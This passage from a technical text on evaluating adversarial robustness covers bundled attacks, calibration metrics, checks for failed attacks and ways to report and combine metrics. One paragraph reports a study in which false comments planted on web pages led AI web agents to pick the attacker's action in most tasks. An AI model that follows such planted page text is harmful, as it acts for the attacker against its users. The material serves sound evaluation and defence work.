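The most damaging single attack has an error rate of 50%, although an attacker who tries both attacks on each input always succeeds. The difference can be much larger. With 100 inputs and 100 attacks that each fool the model on a different input, every attack has an error rate of 1% and the bundle has one of 100%. In general,

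$$\max_a\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_{ia}\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_a\ \ell_{ia},$$

where $\ell_{ia}$ is the damage that attack $a$ does to input $i$.

The worst result depends on the metric. For the error rate, the attacker can stop working on an input as soon as the answer is wrong. For confident errors, Goodfellow has the attacker continue until the confidence in the wrong answer passes the threshold. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) keeps the most confident adversarial example that any attack or restart found for each input. It then counts the test inputs for which the model's confidence in a wrong answer passes the threshold. With a threshold of zero, this gives the ordinary error rate under attack.

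Bundling assumes an attacker who can try many perturbations before using one. This may overestimate the attacker if they have little time or the service bans suspicious accounts. If the model's answers are partly random, the best of many tries may have succeeded by luck. The tester should then choose the perturbation that does best on average over repeated runs and measure its effect with fresh random numbers.

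*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, attack success and expected calibration error (ECE) together. The study tested four models that choose an action on a web page without writing out any reasoning, and added one of two kinds of false comment to each page. The models chose correctly on 91.0% of the clean pages. On 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments made a model choose the attacker's action. Average ECE rose from 2.6% to about 36% under either kind of comment.

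### Worst cases that do not fit together

Suppose a tester bundles attacks on a single bearing and finds these two perturbations:

| | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation 1 | 30° | 40% |
| Perturbation 2 | 3° | 97% |

The largest error is 30° and the highest confidence is 97%, but they come from different perturbations. Putting both in the same row of a table wrongly suggests a confident error of 30°. A system with a confidence threshold of 90% would reject the answer with the 30° error and accept only the one with the smaller error. If large confident errors matter most, the tester needs another attack that maximises the error while keeping the confidence above 90%.

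A table that sorts answers by both correctness and confidence has to use one perturbation per input, so that each input falls into exactly one category and the shares add up to 100%. A simple rule is to pick the perturbation that led to the most harmful outcome across all attacks. For a system that refers unsure answers to a person, the most harmful outcome is wrong and sure, followed by wrong but unsure, then right but unsure.

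The worst case for ECE, as with the calibration certificates, depends on all the inputs together, so choosing the worst perturbation for each input separately may miss it.

The Brier score and the NLL do add up input by input. For a classifier whose labels the attacker can't change, Emde and colleagues derive the largest possible Brier score from the lowest confidence $l_i$ and the highest confidence $u_i$ that an attack can produce on each input. They use the version of the score that looks only at the chosen label:

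$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[c_i\,(1-l_i)^2+(1-c_i)\,u_i^2\right],$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attacker simply lowers the confidence of every right answer and raises that of every wrong one as far as possible.

These confidences need not give the highest ECE. Suppose a model has one right answer, whose confidence the attacker can set anywhere from 80% to 95%, and one wrong answer with a range from 70% to 85%. ECE uses groups that are ten points wide:

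| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Brier score | 80% | 85% | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| Wrong answer moved to the next group | 80% | 79% | 0.332 | 0.495 |

In the first row, both answers share a group with an accuracy of 50% and an average confidence of 82.5%. In the second, each answer has its own group, so underconfidence no longer cancels overconfidence. The attacker gets a much higher ECE by slightly lowering the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

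A tester can calculate the ECE for the complete set of inputs that each attack produces and report the highest value as a lower limit on the worst case. This requires attacks with different objectives. Emde and colleagues ran four attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255 and all labels fixed. They measured a version of ECE whose groups contain equal numbers of predictions:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
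|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Raise the probability of the true label | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the probability of the true label | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the confidence in the chosen label | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| Lower the confidence in the chosen label | 25.17% | 13.54% |

For each network, at least one attack improves calibration, and a different attack does the most damage. A benchmark that used only an attack that raises confidence would have shown the adversarially trained network becoming almost perfectly calibrated under attack.

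Reporting the Brier score alongside ECE helps because the Brier score doesn't depend on how predictions are grouped by confidence. However, it combines accuracy with calibration, so it can get worse when more answers are wrong, even if confidence falls to match. It therefore needs to be reported with accuracy.

### Checking that the attacks work

Two checks require only the existing attack. The first is to vary the budget. A larger budget should never make a bundled attack less successful, and an unlimited budget should let the attacker fool the model on every input. The second is to add steps or restarts, which should eventually make little difference. If accuracy is still falling between 100 and 200 steps, the attack has not converged.

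Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks that look inside the attack:

| Warning sign | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the faulty part with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients |
| The loss changes sharply for tiny random changes to the input | Average the gradient over many such changes |
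| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, failed attempt | Return the best attempt |
| The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete system |
| The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only a few inputs. The tester runs them before the main attack because an attack without a usable gradient wastes time. The next three checks follow the main attack. If they find nothing and the attack still fails, the tester runs the check without a budget.

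Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, with 100 test inputs each. The original evaluations had reported robust accuracies from 32% to 95%, but repairing the attacks reduced them all to 9% or below. The PGD code in four popular software libraries had one of the faults, returning a failed attempt after finding a successful one. As with the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, an absence of warnings doesn't prove robustness.

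A more active check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test input:

1. They make random changes to the input, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. They keep the network except for its last layer, which they replace with a new one that tells the two groups apart.
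3. They run the original attack on this new classifier. Since every change at the edge gets a different label from the clean input, a successful perturbation must exist.
4. They compare the attack's success with that of random guessing.

An attack passes the test if it finds a planted adversarial example for at least 95% of the inputs. The original attacks failed for 11 of 13 published defences. Against one defence, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this failure to a bug that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. When they fixed the bug and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

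If the defence includes a detector, the attack also has to evade the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test if the detector rarely reacts to the new task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. An attack that passes both tests must be taking the detector into account.

The planted examples must also be hard enough to find. If random guessing finds them most of the time, passing the test is little evidence that the attack works, which is probably why one of two faulty evaluations passed. In the other, the attack worked but received the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on inputs that were already misclassified. The test could not detect this error because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs.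 Comparing the stored rows would have revealed it, because some inputs would have gone from wrong to right under attack.

Even a well-known attack can be weak in a particular software library. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. They plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget for each attack $a$, and for an ideal attack that uses the smallest successful perturbation any of the attacks found for each image. An attack's optimality is

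$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero, and $S_a$ and $S_{\text{best}}$ are the areas under the two curves. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the ideal attack scores 1.

No attack reached 100% optimality on average over the models, which is another argument for bundling attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in its original version but 26% in another library. The second version ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbations because it used five random starts by default instead of one. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise testers to inspect an implementation carefully before relying on it. The ranking covers attacks that change labels, so a high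 position doesn't show that an attack is good at manipulating confidence. To test this, a tester could plant examples with a known, high confidence in the wrong label.

### What to report

For numerical predictions, the table should give the RMSE, the median error and the 95th-percentile error, which 95% of the errors do not exceed. A few huge errors raise the RMSE but have little effect on the median. The table should also give tolerance accuracy at several tolerances, including the one the decision requires. The bounds that relate RMSE to accuracy provide a quick check for misprints. The table should include coverage and width if the model predicts intervals, and the NLL if it predicts a distribution.

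Sorting answers by correctness and confidence gives four shares: right and sure, right but unsure, wrong but unsure, and wrong and sure. A variant from Li and colleagues covers only the inputs that the model got right before the attack. It splits wrong answers at 80% confidence, and right answers by whether the attack lowered the probability of the correct action. In six of eight combinations of model and attack, confident errors outnumbered the others. Counting only inputs that the model first got right isolates the effect of the attack, but it leaves fewer inputs for models that are less accurate on clean data, so the benchmark should also report the shares of all inputs.

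Reporting results at several thresholds can show whether a conclusion depends on the tester's choice of threshold. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports results at three thresholds, at which the system accepts between 10% and 53% of the wrong answers to clean images. Accuracy among the accepted answers fell under attack at all three, though by different amounts. The area under the risk–coverage curve, which covers every possible threshold and where lower is better, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

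Budhkar and colleagues provide a good example of why a metric that covers every threshold can't replace the result at the system's own threshold. Their detector, built on CLIP, distinguishes photographs from AI-generated images. The attacker could change only a strip at the bottom of each generated image, covering 22% of its height. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

| | AUC | Accuracy | Fakes passed as real |
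|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.997 [0.993, 1.000] | 0.992 [0.983, 1.000] | 0.010 [0.000, 0.026] |
| Attacked | 0.938 [0.914, 0.961] | 0.820 [0.783, 0.858] | 0.356 [0.289, 0.422] |

AUC is the probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random photograph. It fell by only 0.059, while the share of fakes that passed as real rose to more than a third. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. If all photographs scored below 10% and an attack lowered every fake from 99% to 30%, AUC would stay at 1, but a detector with a threshold of 50% would miss every fake. When AUC is high, a lower threshold could catch many of the attacked images but would also cause more false alarms, and the operator would have to know about the attack to lower it.

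Accuracy also understates the problem because it averages over photographs and fakes. The attacker changed only the fakes, which were half of the test images, so accuracy fell by about half as much as the detection rate.

The attacked values in the table are close to those that Budhkar and colleagues report for a single perturbation shared by all images. A separate perturbation for each image did much more damage. The AUC was 0.705, and the detector classified 78.0% of fakes as real. They report an accuracy of 0.885 for that attack, which can't be right for a balanced test set. If the detector classified every photograph correctly, its accuracy would still be only $(1+0.22)/2=0.61$. Reporting results separately for photographs and fakes would have exposed the mistake.

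The intervals come from the bootstrap. The tester resamples the test set with replacement, keeping its original size, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The tester then recalculates each metric and repeats the procedure, 2,000 times in this study. The middle 95% of each metric's values form its interval. Each draw should keep all the results for an input together. A comparison of two models should use the same draws for both, because some inputs are hard for every model.

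The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test inputs. Measuring variation between training runs or random starts of the attack requires repeated runs. The bootstrap also fails for rare events. If the test set contains no confident errors, neither will any of the 2,000 resampled sets, and the interval will be 0% to 0%. A better upper limit in that case is about $3/N$, or 3% for 100 inputs.

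### Three models and 100 bearings

Suppose three models each estimate 100 bearings under attack, with one attacked version of each input. The tolerance is 2° and the confidence threshold is 90%. Every sure answer has 95% confidence, and every unsure answer has 60%. Every right answer is off by 1°.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 65 | 45 | 25 |
| Right but unsure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
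| Wrong but unsure | 10 | 25 | 44 |
| Wrong and sure | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Error of each wrong answer | 20° | 4° | 10° |
| RMSE | 9.0° | 2.6° | 6.7° |
| Median error | 1° | 1° | 1° |
| 95th-percentile error | 20° | 4° | 10° |
| Accuracy at 2° | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy at 5° | 80% | 100% | 55% |
| Accuracy at 10° | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

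P has the highest accuracy at 2° and the best Brier score and ECE. Q has the smallest errors, and R makes almost no confident errors.

If the system passes unsure answers to a person, the total cost is the number of unsure answers plus $k$ times the number of confident errors. With $k=10$, which corresponds to the 90% threshold, the total cost is $25+100=125$ for P, $40+150=190$ for Q and $74+10=84$ for R. Checking all 100 bearings by hand would cost 100, so P is worse than having no model, even though it leads on accuracy, Brier score and ECE. R's higher ECE comes almost entirely from its unsure answers, which are right only 41% of the time instead of 60%. That does no harm here because a person checks them anyway.

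With $k=3$, P costs 55, R 77 and Q 85, so P is the best choice. (The threshold would drop to 67%, but the system would still accept the same answers.)

Q performs best on the ship. Its 4° errors misplace the other vessel by about 70 m, which is within the 100 m safety margin, while P's wrong answers misplace it by 347 m and R's by 174 m. At the 5.7° tolerance this decision requires, none of Q's answers count as wrong.

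### Ways to combine the metrics

A weighted sum turns each metric into a score and adds the scores. For the three models, let accuracy score 0 at 50% and 1 at 90%, RMSE score 0 at 10° and 1 at 0°, and confident errors score 0 at 20% and 1 at 0%. The weights then decide the winner:

| Weights for accuracy, RMSE and confident errors | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | **0.57** | 0.35 | 0.33 |
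| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.31 | **0.54** | 0.41 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.47 | 0.35 | **0.66** |
| Equal | 0.45 | 0.41 | **0.47** |
| Equal, with RMSE scoring 0 at 20° | **0.60** | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how each metric is scaled. In the last row, changing only the RMSE scale puts P ahead of R. A weighted sum also lets a good score on one metric offset a dangerous result on another. A weighted sum makes sense if the weights come from the real consequences of errors, as in the calculation with $k$.

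Minimum requirements prevent such compensation. If a model needs at least 60% accuracy, an RMSE of at most 7° and at most 5% confident errors, none of the three qualifies. That may be the most useful result for a buyer, and a weighted ranking would have hidden it. The drawback is that a model with 5.1% confident errors fails while one with 4.9% passes, even though sampling error can be larger than that difference. R made one confident error in 100, but an exact 95% interval for its true rate reaches 5.4%, so it is uncertain whether R meets even the requirement on which it does best.

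Dominance avoids weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. None of the three models dominates another on accuracy, RMSE and confident errors, but P dominates Q if RMSE is left out. Each added metric makes dominance rarer. If ten metrics were unrelated, a given model would beat another on all ten with a probability of $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Real metrics are often correlated, but dominance is still better for discarding poor models than for choosing a winner.

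Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, combine confidence and perturbation size in a single number, the adversarial hypervolume. They start from the margin, which is the probability of the true label minus that of its closest rival. If $F(z)$ is the lowest margin that an attack of size $z$ can achieve, with negative values set to zero, the hypervolume is approximately

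$$\mathrm{AH}\approx\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^\varepsilon F(z)\,dz .$$

The benchmark attacks each image at ten evenly spaced perturbation budgets and averages the results. The curve $F$ contains the non-dominated points, where the attacker can reduce the margin further only by using a larger perturbation.

With four budgets, two models might have these margins on one image:

| Share of the full budget | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Hypervolume |
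|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Model T | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

S has the larger hypervolume, but only T still gives the right answer at the full budget. Guo, Gong and colleagues saw a similar result when they removed the artificially generated images from their training data. The hypervolume under $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 0.462 to 0.563, while robust accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84%. They attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that an evaluation needs both metrics.

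Under this formula, overconfidence can easily raise the score. On a fixed set of attacked images, lowering the temperature pushes the margin of every right answer towards 1 without changing any answers. The hypervolume then approaches the average accuracy over the different budgets. An error with 51% confidence also counts the same as one with 99%, because every negative margin becomes zero. The hypervolume is useful for comparing resistance across budgets, but it can't replace the share of confident errors.

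### Objections to using many metrics

A developer with ten metrics can advertise the one that looks best. If two models are equally good and the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one metric shows a significant difference at the usual 5% level is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The remedy is to name the main metric, the threshold and the tolerance before the test, and to publish all the planned results with the stored rows. Requiring a single metric would also prevent this selection, but someone has to choose that metric, and its weaknesses then affect every comparison.

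The objection about computing time applies mainly to attacks. Once the predictions exist, calculating another metric takes almost no time, but five attacks on 1,000 images with 2,000 passes each require ten million passes through the model. For the error rate, later attacks can skip inputs that earlier ones have already broken, though attacks on confidence or error size still have to run on them. A faster attack may also be nearly as good. In one of the ImageNet tests by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, an attack called PDPGD reached an optimality of 97.3% in less than a third of the time that APGD took to reach 98.0%. Evaluators can also run the slowest attacks on only a random sample. With 500 inputs, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect the collapses that faulty evaluations have hidden.

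Using several metrics makes rankings less clear, and the example with P, Q and R has no overall winner. Ranking by accuracy alone would put P first but ignore every other metric. A benchmark can still publish a clear ranking for each decision, using that decision's costs and minimum requirements. When the decision is unknown, as on a public leaderboard for general research, the table can be sorted by robust accuracy by default and include columns for the error sizes and the four shares, so that readers can sort it for their own use.
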